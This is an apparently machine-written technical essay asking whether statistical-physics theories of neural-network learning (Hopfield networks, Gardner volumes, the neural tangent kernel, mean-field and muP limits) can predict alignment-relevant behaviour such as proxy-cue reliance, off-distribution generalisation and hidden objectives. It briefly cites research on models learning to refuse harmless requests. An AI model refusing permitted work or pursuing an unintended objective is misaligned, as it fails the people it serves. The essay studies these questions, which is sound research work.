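# Statistical physics and effective theories of deep learning as a candidate theory for AI alignment

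## What alignment asks of a theory and what physics-style theories of learning offer

Statistical physics explains the large-scale behaviour of systems with very many parts, such as gases and magnets, without tracking each part. Since the early 1980s, physicists have applied its methods to artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, which also consist of very many simple parts. The resulting theories describe how fast a network's errors fall, how much data it needs, and in what order it learns things. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Whether these theories help with alignment depends on what they predict.

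### How a network learns

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada 2026) starts with the task of telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, three per pixel, and the task is to find a function that turns those numbers into the answer "cat" or "dog". A neural network is such a function, with adjustable numbers called parameters. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Most of the parameters are weights, and large modern networks have hundreds of billions of parameters.

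Nobody sets these by hand. Training starts from random values and reduces the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its data. The usual method is gradient descent. At each step a program works out which way a small change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves all the parameters a little that way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, ∇L for the slope of the loss, and η for the size of the step.

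Training examples are drawn from the training distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible input. Practitioners keep some examples back as a test set, because a network could memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones. The test examples normally come from the same distribution, so a good test score is little evidence of how the network will behave on off-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind that training did not contain.

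Training a model on one example also changes its output on others. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns how similar the model treats them as being, and so how much training on one changes the output on the other. The simplest case is a model that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, f(x) = w·x. A gradient step on example x changes the weights in proportion to x. This changes the output on another input x′ in proportion to x·x′ (the sum of the products of matching entries), so x·x′ is this model's kernel.

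Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that experimenters can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, which is more than researchers in most sciences can measure. In their view, complexity makes prediction hard, because the parts interact and the data have structure that nobody has managed to describe simply.

### Four questions for a theory

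Someone about to deploy a powerful system would want a theory of learning to answer these:

1. When several behaviours fit the training data equally well, which one does the network learn?
2. What does it do off-distribution?
3. Does it pursue an objective of its own, and if so, which?
4. How often do rare, severe failures occur?

Machine-learning papers often use "objective" for the loss, but here it means what a trained system's behaviour is organised to bring about. A system could pursue an end other than minimising the loss and still reach just as low a loss, if pursuing that end also scored well throughout training. Gradient descent would then have exerted no pressure to remove that end.

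The questions overlap because a system's objective is mostly visible off-distribution, when its old methods stop working and it finds new ones to reach the same end. The question about rare failures is somewhat different because its answer is a frequency, possibly a very small one.

### From a gas to a network

A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, too many to track. Physicists let the number of molecules go to infinity, where random fluctuations average out, and look for a few quantities that are enough to describe the whole system. Such quantities are called order parameters. For a gas, pressure, volume and temperature are enough. Physicists then derive a relation between them, PV = nRT, and test it. As Simon and colleagues note, the derivation assumes infinitely many particles, yet the law describes real parcels of gas accurately.

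*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) maps concepts from statistical physics onto neural networks. The loss corresponds to energy, the parameters to the microscopic variables, and the randomness in training to temperature. Huang and Deng warn that the match is loose, because the loss surface depends on the data and the noise in training need not lead to the equilibrium that textbook statistical physics assumes.

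The approach began with a model of memory in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982). Hopfield connected N neurons, each on or off, to one another. To store a set of patterns, he strengthened the connection between two neurons for every pattern in which they agreed and weakened it for every pattern in which they differed. He then defined an energy, E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ VᵢVⱼ, where T is the connection strengths and V is the neurons' states, and showed that every switch of a neuron lowers it. A network started from a damaged pattern therefore moves to states of lower energy, usually ending at the nearest stored pattern. In simulations with 100 neurons, the network almost always recalled five stored patterns exactly. When it stored fifteen, about half evolved into something quite different, and Hopfield put the limit at roughly 0.15N patterns.

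Hopfield was interested in behaviour that survives changes of detail. He compared it to sound waves, which require molecules to collide but can arise under any reasonable law of force between them. He tested this on his own model by keeping only the sign of each connection. With nine memories, the simplified model made about as many errors as the full model did with twelve. Physicists call this insensitivity to detail universality, and the hope of finding it in deep learning motivates much of the later work.

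Hopfield had fixed a rule for setting a network's weights, but in 1987 and 1988 Elizabeth Gardner studied all the weightings that would work. *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (Malatesta, 2023) explains the calculation for the perceptron, a single neuron that takes a weighted sum of N inputs and outputs its sign. The perceptron has to classify P random examples, each labelled by a coin flip. If the weights have a fixed overall length, each weighting is a point on a sphere, and each example rules out half of the sphere. Gardner computed the volume Z that remains after all P examples.

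Z varies from one random dataset to the next, and its plain average misleads, because a few lucky datasets with enormous surviving volumes dominate it. So the calculation averages ln Z instead, which gives the value for a typical dataset:

Z ≈ e^(Nφ), with φ the limit of ⟨ln Z⟩/N as N grows

A single order parameter then describes all the geometry. It is the overlap q between two surviving weightings drawn at random, which is 0 when they point in unrelated directions and 1 when they coincide. The overlap rises with P/N, the number of examples per weight, and reaches 1 at P/N = 2, beyond which no weighting fits. Cover had already proved this capacity by other means in 1965, so physicists could check their less rigorous method against his result. According to *The space of interactions in neural networks* (1989), the method also gives the typical number of networks that make a given number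 of errors and the distribution of overlaps between networks.

The variant in which every weight must be +1 or −1 matters more for alignment. Its capacity drops to about 0.83 examples per weight, and its typical solutions are isolated, meaning that a fixed fraction of all the weights must be flipped to get from one to the nearest other solution. Malatesta reports that quite simple algorithms still find solutions, even though the search should be very hard. The solutions they find lie in dense clusters, which are exponentially rarer than isolated solutions. When the labels follow a rule instead of being random, the clustered solutions also do better on new examples. So, at least in this model, predicting which solution training finds requires a theory of the training process as well as a count of the solutions.

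In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) studied networks that learn a rule from labelled examples, and predicted how the average error on new inputs changes as the number of examples grows. They found that the number of examples must generally grow in proportion to the number of weights for the error to keep falling. If the network's weights and neurons vary smoothly, the error eventually shrinks as an inverse power of the number of examples. Without that smoothness, the error can drop suddenly from a high value to zero at a critical number of examples, which physicists call a phase transition.

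### Averages and guarantees

Computer scientists had a different tradition, which sought guarantees. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, set the two side by side. Take a finite list F of candidate functions, and call a function's error ε the chance that it mislabels a fresh input. It agrees with m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. The cautious way to use this is to treat every function worse than some threshold as if it sat exactly at the threshold. That gives a bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits the examples has error at most

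ln(|F|/δ) / m

The bound for a finite list of candidate rules holds for any source of inputs and any target rule, but this generality makes it loose. Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory extends the bound to infinite lists by replacing the size of the list with a measure of its complexity, and it guarantees nothing when the number of examples is smaller than that measure. Haussler and colleagues cite experiments on handwritten digits in which networks did well with fewer examples than weights, which is roughly the range where the bound gives no guarantee.

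Their alternative follows the physicists in sorting the functions by true error. If Q functions have error ε, then on average Q(1 − ε)^m of them remain consistent with m examples. A larger Q raises this number and more examples lower it, and the balance between the two can reproduce the sudden drops that the general bound misses. But the approach requires knowing the input distribution. Like the physicists, Simon and colleagues openly choose accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds.

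This trade is reasonable for predicting a loss curve but worse for predicting rare disasters. By the formula above, a system that fails on one input in a million will still get 100,000 random examples all right about nine times in ten, and the fault will barely change its average loss. If that system handles a hundred million inputs a day, it will fail a hundred times a day on average. In an average error, a harmless slip and a catastrophe also count as one mistake each.

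Classical generalization guarantees would not be enough for alignment either. They define the error ε over the distribution that supplied the training examples, so the bound does not apply to inputs from a different distribution.

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that, according to its *Press release* (2024), used tools from physics to lay the foundation of today's machine learning. Hinton had built on Hopfield's network to make the Boltzmann machine, which learns the characteristic features of its data from examples. In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors proposed the name "learning mechanics" for the theory they see emerging. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an announcement from Simon's employer, Imbue, calls the regularities found so far "the gas laws of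 deep learning".

One open problem that Simon and colleagues list is whether networks minimise some precise notion of complexity among the functions with low loss. This is close to the alignment question of which behaviour a network learns. They have no general answer yet, and they place the study of a model's goals at a level they call psychology, which is the farthest from their own.

### Six cues that agree in training

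A small example shows what an answer would have to contain. In the earlier case of cats and dogs, suppose that every cat in the training pictures sat on a red cushion and no dog did. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The classifier receives six numbers. Five are weak cues from the animal itself, such as its ears and muzzle, and each equals y. The sixth represents the cushion and equals 2y because the cushion is so easy to see. The cushion is a proxy cue, meaning that it agrees with the intended cues throughout training but can disagree with them later.

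The classifier outputs a weighted sum, f = w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆, and the loss is the squared difference between f and y. It reaches zero whenever

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅ + 2w₆ = 1

That is one equation for six unknowns, so infinitely many weightings fit perfectly. If a dog is on the cushion, or a cat is on the bare floor, the proxy's sign flips while the other five cues stay the same, and the output becomes y(1 − 4w₆). The answer is then right exactly when w₆ is below a quarter.

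| Weighting | Each weak cue | Proxy cue | Output for a cat in training | Output for a cat off the cushion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cues only | 1/5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1 | 3/7 |
| Tie | 1/10 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Proxy only | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 |

All four have zero loss and would get a perfect score on held-back pictures from the same source. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them, and neither can the bounds that Haussler and colleagues discuss, because each has an error of exactly zero on the training distribution.

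Counting solutions in Gardner's manner does not settle it either. Suppose a weighting is picked at random from all those of a fixed length that give the right sign in training. When the proxy is flipped, it still gives the right sign about 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin. (The ordinary input and the flipped one lie 83.6 degrees apart in six dimensions, and the share is 1 − 83.6/180.) How the parameters combine to make the weights and where gradient descent starts determine which solution training reaches. One can work out the result exactly in two settings, the neural tangent kernel and deep linear networks.

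Relying on a cue is much simpler than having an objective. Whatever its weights, this classifier only turns six numbers into one. It has no means to choose between, and no end that it could reach by another route if the first were blocked. The example therefore tests whether a theory can predict which behaviour training selects and what happens off-distribution, but not whether it can account for objectives.

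## The neural tangent kernel and why it cannot describe how goals are acquired

The linear classifier in the cat example has a fixed kernel, x·x′. A neural network also has a kernel, but it normally changes as the network learns. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that the kernel stays fixed if the hidden layers are infinitely wide, meaning that each has infinitely many neurons. One can then solve for the network's outputs throughout training, including on inputs outside the training data.

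### From a network to a kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x when its parameters are θ. As long as the parameters stay close to their starting values θ₀, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists the slope of the output with respect to each parameter. Apart from the constant first term, this is a weighted sum like the linear classifier, with the slopes in place of the raw input. Its kernel is therefore the same sum of products, taken over slopes:

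K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Two inputs count as similar if the same small changes to the parameters would alter the output on both.

Now let the loss be half the sum of squared errors, and let training follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. The output on any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

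Each training example xᵢ changes the output on x in proportion to the remaining error on xᵢ and to the similarity between xᵢ and x. The equation holds for any network if one recalculates K at every moment of training. In an infinitely wide network, K keeps its initial value throughout training.

### Why each weight barely moves

It may seem odd that the parameters can stay near θ₀ while the output changes a great deal. The explanation is that a wide network has so many of them. Take a network with one input, one hidden layer of n neurons and one output:

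f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(uⱼx)

Here φ is the fixed nonlinear function, and the weights uⱼ and vⱼ start as random numbers of typical size 1. The factor 1/√n stops the initial output from growing with the width. It also makes the slope of the output with respect to any single weight about 1/√n, so training moves each weight by only about 1/√n. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, that is roughly one per cent of the weight's starting size.

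Each weight changes the output by its slope times its movement, or about 1/n. Gradient descent moves all 2n weights in directions that reduce the error, so their effects add up to a change that does not shrink with width. The linear approximation leaves out terms that are each the product of two movements and a factor of 1/√n, or about 1/n^(3/2). The n terms of this kind add up to at most about 1/√n, which goes to zero as the network widens.

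The hidden neurons barely change either. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, calculate that each neuron's activation (the number it passes on) moves by about 1/√n. This is the lazy regime, in which the output changes but the internal features hardly move and the NTK stays fixed. The NTK is also an average over many neurons, so its random fluctuations cancel, much as they do in a gas. Jacot and colleagues proved that the resulting kernel depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the spread of its initial weights.

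### What a fixed kernel predicts

With K fixed, the equation for df/dt has an exact solution. At the end of training, the output on any input x, averaged over random starts, is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the training labels, K is the table of kernel values between every pair of training examples, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each example. This is kernel regression. The output is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the kernel and the inputs. An individual network's output also includes a random offset, which comes from its initial weights and is zero on the training examples.

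The solution also gives the speed of learning. The error on the training examples can be split into patterns, the eigenvectors of K, that evolve independently. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the error shrinks as e^(−λt). For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found three largest eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error along the first pattern, whose value is almost the same for every digit, therefore decays about 42 times as fast as the error along the second. Stopping training early leaves the slow patterns unlearned, and these are often the noisy ones.

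To test this, they chose a target that differed from the network's starting output only along the second pattern, and trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000. In theory, the error should decay exponentially along that pattern and stay at zero along the others. Wider networks matched this more closely. In another experiment, with four training points on a circle, networks only 50 neurons wide ended up with about the predicted mean and spread of outputs. The predicted speed was less accurate, as narrow networks seemed to learn faster than wide ones, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

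Since the formula covers every input, we can also use it to calculate the average error on new inputs for a given target function, and how that error falls as examples are added. It falls quickly if the target lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and slowly otherwise. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby had already derived learning curves of this kind for much simpler networks.

### The cat off its cushion

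In the six-cue example, every cat in training has the input x = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2), where the 2 is the cushion, and every dog has −x. Gradient descent from zero weights only adds multiples of the training inputs, so the final weights are proportional to x. To fit the labels, they must be 1/9 on each weak cue and 2/9 on the cushion. These weights have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit the labels perfectly.

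For a cat on the bare floor instead of its cushion, the output is 5/9 − 4/9 = +1/9, so the intended cues narrowly outweigh the others. The kernel gives the same number, because a training cat has similarity 9 to itself and 5 − 4 = 1 to the cat on the floor, a ratio of 1/9.

The result does not require a linear classifier. In the lazy regime, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no constant terms, whose neurons pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero, also gives an average output of exactly 1/9 for the cat off its cushion. However, the result changes with how strongly the cushion registers. If the cushion contributed s instead of 2, the similarity would be 5 − s², so the cushion would determine the classification once s exceeded about 2.24.

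In this example, the theory predicts which behaviour training selects and what happens off-distribution, which the classical bounds did not determine. But the preference for a small sum of squares is specific to the lazy regime. Yang and Hu describe a toy model by Woodworth and colleagues that left this regime when its initial parameters were very small, and training then tended toward a different solution.

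### Nothing new forms inside

The kernel determines how similar any two inputs are, and it is fixed at initialization, before any training data are used. Training can therefore only reweight the features supplied by the random initial weights, not learn new ones from the data.

A small calculation shows how much a fixed kernel limits learning. Suppose that each input is a list of 100 random signs, +1 or −1, and that the correct label is the product of two of them, but the learner isn't told which two. There are 4,950 possible pairs. After m examples, kernel regression can only produce weighted sums of m functions, one for each example. The 4,950 possible targets are uncorrelated, so m functions can capture, on average, at most a fraction m/4,950 of a target. Even after 495 examples, the average squared error is at least 90 per cent of the error from always answering zero. This holds for every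 kernel chosen before the labels are known.

Searching through the pairs would nearly always find the right one within 20 examples, since each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. A network trained by gradient descent may be much slower than this search, but if it can grow a neuron that responds to the right pair, the kernel's limitation does not apply to it. Yang and Hu cite two proofs of this kind of advantage. Li, Ma and Zhang proved it for finite networks over their NTKs, and Chizat and Bach showed that an infinite-width limit with moving features (the mean-field limit) can pick out a few relevant directions among many input dimensions, while the NTK limit cannot.

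Experiments on real data support the same conclusion. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in earlier work by Arora and colleagues, infinite-width kernels did well on datasets of a few hundred examples but fell behind on standard tasks.

The consequences are worst for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large general dataset before being adapted to a particular use. A common way to adapt a model is to replace its last layer and train the new one on the existing features. The result depends only on how similar those features make different inputs. In the lazy regime, pretraining doesn't change this similarity, so the new layer does no better than it would on the features of a random network. Yang and Hu prove that, in this limit, pretraining gives no benefit even when the whole network is retrained.

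Yang and Hu illustrated this with word2vec, an early language-learning method that assigns each word a list of numbers by learning to predict words from their neighbours. Good lists can be used to solve analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". They trained on 100 million characters of Wikipedia and computed the infinite-width results exactly. With the maximal update parameterization (μP), a scaling of weights and learning rates that lets features change during training, the infinitely wide network solved 43.3 per cent of the analogies, against 42.6 per cent for a network 1,024 neurons wide. On a larger Wikipedia extract the figures were 56.5 and 55.7 per cent. The NTK limit scored practically zero on both, because its word lists stay random and its answers are effectively random guesses from a vocabulary of more than 70,000 words. When Yang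 and Hu plotted the lists for American cities and states, the cities separated from the states in the feature-learning network but stayed mixed with them in the NTK limit.

They also tested few-shot learning, in which a network is given one handwritten example of each of five unfamiliar characters and must then recognise new examples. This test keeps the last layer after pretraining, so the theory allows the NTK limit to benefit from pretraining. For a linear network, the NTK limit still reached only 41.7 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 20 per cent. A linear network with just eight hidden neurons reached 64.5 per cent.

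Ordinary wide networks can learn features, as the word2vec networks of ordinary width did. The NTK limit is a poor model of them in this respect, which matters most for what they come to represent.

The implications for goals are less clear than the word2vec result. A lazily trained network can imitate a system that has an objective. Jacot and colleagues proved that, for suitable networks and inputs of equal length, the kernel can fit any labels, including the actions of an agent pursuing any goal. But on inputs outside the training set, the network's output is still a blend of training labels, weighted by a similarity fixed at random initialisation. If the agent's usual route to its goal is blocked, the network will switch to another route only if the new situation happens to be close, under the fixed kernel, to examples in which the agent took that other route. Nothing in training pushes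 the network towards a single internal representation of the goal that many different routes could share.

This argument assumes that the objectives worth worrying about depend on features learned in training. Nobody has proved this in general, but it seems very likely for language models, because so much of what they can do comes from pretraining, which would be useless in the lazy regime.

### A kernel taken after pretraining

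A serious objection is that this argument concerns networks that start from random weights, whereas much of the training meant to shape a language model's behaviour is fine-tuning, which starts from a pretrained model. The NTK calculated at the pretrained weights reflects everything the model learned in pretraining, including any concepts and dispositions it has. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, a fixed kernel might describe how it strengthens or weakens those dispositions.

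Malladi and colleagues worked out when this should happen. They assume that, given a suitable prompt, the pretrained model's error on the new task tends to zero as the model gets wider, even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then has little to correct, and they prove that it stays close to linear, with a nearly constant kernel. A good prompt matters because it turns the new task into one that pretraining already covered. For example, to classify a film review, one can append "It was" and let the model fill in "great" or "terrible".

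They tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model pretrained to fill in missing words and small by today's standards. Each training set had 16 or 64 examples per label. The kernel consistently reached at least 90 per cent of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and on 8 of those the fine-tuning itself looked linear. On one set of film reviews, with 16 examples per label, the kernel scored 88.3 per cent and fine-tuning 89.0. On a task of classifying questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, the kernel scored 56.0 and fine-tuning 80.3.

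These results are encouraging, but the test for "linear" was lenient. A task passed if the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and Malladi and colleagues say they picked the thresholds by hand. They also compared the approximation with fine-tuning on ordinary test examples from the same tasks, so the agreement is little evidence of how well the approximation works on off-distribution inputs. One exception was a news-classification task that the kernel could solve, but on which fine-tuning with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, did not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have kept it linear, and that the rate giving the best results was larger.

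Some later work encourages linearity during fine-tuning instead of only testing for it. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) accept that fine-tuning is not always close to linear, and add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the pretrained weights. Their bound on how far the weights can move grows steadily with training time if there is no penalty, but with the penalty it levels off at a value proportional to the model's initial error on the new task and inversely proportional to λ. Too strong a penalty can make the fine-tuned model worse. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites experimental support for the linear approximation in pretrained language models. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) builds on a result by Sun and Raskutti that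 extends the fixed-kernel theory to fully connected networks with pretrained starting weights.

In both the theorem of Malladi and colleagues and the bound of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues, fine-tuning stays near-linear when the model starts with little error on the new task. This condition suits training that amplifies something already present in the model, but it fits much less well with training meant to teach the model something it cannot yet do.

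### How one example changes the answer to another

The kernel remains useful even when it drifts, because it still governs each single step. Ren and Sutherland used this to analyse the fine-tuning of language models. Their formula, as *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates it, gives the change in the log-probabilities of the model's possible answers to prompt x′ after one step of training on prompt x with answer y:

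Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

G measures how far the model's current answer to x is from y. K, the model's current NTK, determines how correcting that error affects x′, and A converts the effect into a change in log-probabilities. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the formula to models that refuse harmless requests. If the kernel value between a harmful and a harmless prompt is large, training the model to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other. Because the full calculation takes so much compute, the paper considers only the first token (roughly, the first word) of the answer and approximates the kernel.

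According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland checked in language models that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. This condition is weaker than a constant kernel, which they did not need.

Preference training raises the probability of answers that people preferred and lowers that of answers they rejected. The same kernel analysis explains an unwelcome side effect, in which training amplifies a disposition the model already had. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last. This raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, so the favourite's score rises ten times as much as the runner-up's. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, and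 finds that the preferred and rejected answers can both lose probability over time. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to models that also take images, and traces the problem to rejected answers that already had low probability.

A fixed kernel also allows data attribution, meaning tracing a model's output back to the examples that produced it. Under near-linear fine-tuning, the final output is

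f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

with f₀ the pretrained model and one term for each fine-tuning example. An auditor who found a bad answer could look for the largest terms. Simon and colleagues count data attribution among the areas where theory has already guided practice. The terms need some care, because each αᵢ depends on all the examples together. Deleting an example and training again would change the other terms as well. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) breaks the kernel down further by position in the text, which might eventually allow attribution to parts of an example. Linearity has a related use in editing models. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes how it makes the result more predictable when engineers add together the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs.

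In alignment work, the kernel of a pretrained model could help predict whether a behaviour trained in one setting will spread to another, and which examples are responsible. Researchers can also compute it for off-distribution inputs if they already have those inputs, but it remains unclear how reliable the prediction is there. The prediction may also be unreliable for long training runs. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel can describe the later stages of training with Adam when each step averages over many examples.

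The larger gap is f₀, the pretrained model's own answer. Attribution divides up what fine-tuning added but leaves f₀ as a single unexplained term. If a model already had some objective before fine-tuning, it would be in that term. Pretraining also shapes the kernel. In the cat example, if pretraining had made the cushion register at 2.5 instead of 2, the same fine-tuning would give −1/9 instead of +1/9 for the cat off its cushion, and the classifier would call it a dog. Once someone has measured the 2.5, kernel theory predicts that reversal exactly, but it cannot explain how pretraining produced that value.

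## Infinite-width limits in which features are learned

The neural tangent kernel cannot explain how pretraining might make a cushion register at 2.5 instead of 2, but infinite width does not cause this limitation. Scaling the output by a different power of the width makes every neuron move during training, and one can still calculate what an infinitely wide network learns.

### Dividing by the width

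The lazy network with one hidden layer multiplied its sum over neurons by 1/√n. Suppose the factor is 1/n instead:

f(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(uⱼx)

At the start, the n terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum is about √n, so the output is about 1/√n and vanishes as the network widens. The slope of the output with respect to any one weight is now only about 1/n. If each weight moved by 1/√n, as in the lazy regime, the output would change by no more than about 1/√n. To fit a label of size 1, the weights have to move by roughly their own starting size, however wide the network is. One also multiplies the learning rate by n, because with such small slopes training would otherwise get slower as the network widens.

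Yang and Hu solve the linear case, in which φ leaves its input unchanged. With one input, four numbers describe the whole infinite network, and with a single training example and very small steps these reduce to two. A neuron that started with weights u₀ and v₀ later has

u = a u₀ + b v₀,  v = a v₀ + b u₀

and the network's output is 2abx. If the label is 1 for the input 1, training starts at a = 1 and b = 0 and ends at about a = 1.10 and b = 0.46. The incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron, unrelated at the start, end with a correlation of 0.71. The NTK, which equals 2(a² + b²) here, grows from 2 to 2.83, so learning speeds up as it goes on.

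We can now show how pretraining could change the importance of the cushion. We pretrain a network with six inputs on pictures of the cushion alone, with the sixth input and the label both equal to 1. Only the weights attached to the cushion input change, and their average square rises from 1 to a² + b² = 1.41. We then replace the last layer and train the new one on the cats and dogs, keeping the hidden layer fixed. A training cat's similarity to itself is 5 + 1.41 × 4 = 10.66, and its similarity to a cat off its cushion is 5 − 5.66 = −0.66. The output for the cat off its cushion is therefore −0.66/10.66 = −0.06, so the classifier calls it a dog. In the lazy regime, the same pretraining would have left the output at +1/9. Feature learning has in effect raised the cushion input from 2 to 2.38, just above the 2.24 at which the answer flips.

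### An equation for the distribution of neurons

Most networks are not linear, and their neurons do not all follow the same simple rule. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) gives an equation for the general case with one hidden layer. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden used the same scaling that year, as did Chizat and Bach.

Let θ now stand for all the weights of a single neuron, and σ(x; θ) for what that neuron contributes to the output. The output is an average over neurons, so swapping two of them changes nothing, and only their distribution ρ(θ) matters. As the width grows and the training steps shrink, this distribution follows

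∂ρ/∂t = 2∇·(ρ∇Ψ), with Ψ(θ) = −E[(y − f(x)) σ(x; θ)]

where E is an average over the data. Ψ is low for a neuron whose contribution matches the error that the network still makes, and each neuron slides down the slope of Ψ. As the neurons move, the remaining error changes, and Ψ changes with it. Mei and colleagues compare the neurons to the particles of a gas, which a density can describe when there are enough of them.

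With squared error, the loss is a convex function of ρ, so it has no false minima. Training can still get stuck, because neurons move continuously and cannot jump from one region to another. Mei and colleagues gave an example in which they trained 800 neurons to tell apart two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads, using an unusual nonlinearity that dips before it rises. Starting weights of scale 0.1 and 0.4 led to different end points, one with low loss and one with high loss, and the equation predicted both.

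They also tested whether the equation could describe a network as it learned the relevant features. The inputs had 320 dimensions, and the two classes differed along only 60 of them. Because the data were highly symmetric, four quantities were enough to describe each neuron: its outgoing weight, its constant term, and the lengths of its incoming weights inside and outside the relevant dimensions. The predicted loss closely matched the measured loss, including during long flat stretches when the network seemed to be learning nothing.

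The guarantee behind the equation is much weaker than these experiments suggest. Mei and colleagues bound the gap between a real network of n neurons and the equation by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√n but grows as e^(CT) with training time T, for some constant C. Extending training by a time of 1/C with the same guarantee would take about seven times as many neurons. They don't expect a better bound in general, because the theorem also has to cover unstable cases, in which small differences grow.

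The lazy regime is a special case of the same equation. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) multiplies the average over neurons by an adjustable factor α and slows the neurons down by the same factor. If α is large, the network can fit the labels with only tiny movements of its neurons. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. With α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With α = 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

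### Scaling every layer of a deep network

Yang and Hu asked which limits exist for networks of any depth. They let the starting weights of each layer and the learning rate scale as any power of the width n, and kept the combinations in which training changes the output and nothing diverges. They proved that each of these either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. Which one it does depends on an exponent r. The features in the last hidden layer change by about n^(−r), so they keep changing at infinite width only if r = 0. The NTK scaling has r = ½, as does the default scaling of common software once its learning rate is low enough to be stable. The proof assumes one of two smooth nonlinearities and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width.

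The maximal update parameterization (μP) is the only stable scaling in which every layer changes as much as it can. The table compares it with the standard scaling, leaving out constants that do not depend on the width n.

| Layer | Starting weights, standard | Starting weights, μP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1/n | n |
| Middle | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1 |
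| Last | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

These rules follow from how sums grow. The sum of n terms of size 1 has size about √n if their signs are random, and n if their signs agree. A middle layer starts with random weights, so weights of size 1/√n keep its output at about size 1. Gradient descent, however, builds the change in the layer's weights out of the activations that reach it, and similar activations reach it at the next step, so the terms that this change adds to the output reinforce one another.

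In μP, the last layer of a network of width n starts with weights of size 1/n, so the slope of the output with respect to each hidden activation is also about 1/n. A learning rate of 1 then changes a middle layer's weights by about 1/n each. Together, n such changes with matching signs alter each activation by about 1. The first layer has a fixed number of inputs regardless of width, so it needs a learning rate of n to change its activations by about 1. The last layer receives activations of size 1, so a learning rate of 1/n changes its weights by about 1/n each, and together these changes move the output by about 1.

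Under the standard scaling, the last layer's weights are √n times larger than under μP, so a single step with a learning rate of 1 in the middle layers would change the output by about n. Reducing the rate to 1/n prevents this, but it also shrinks the change in each activation to about 1/√n, which puts the network back in the lazy regime. Engineers use μP mainly because a learning rate tuned on a small model stays close to the best one for a large model.

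### Order parameters for a deep network

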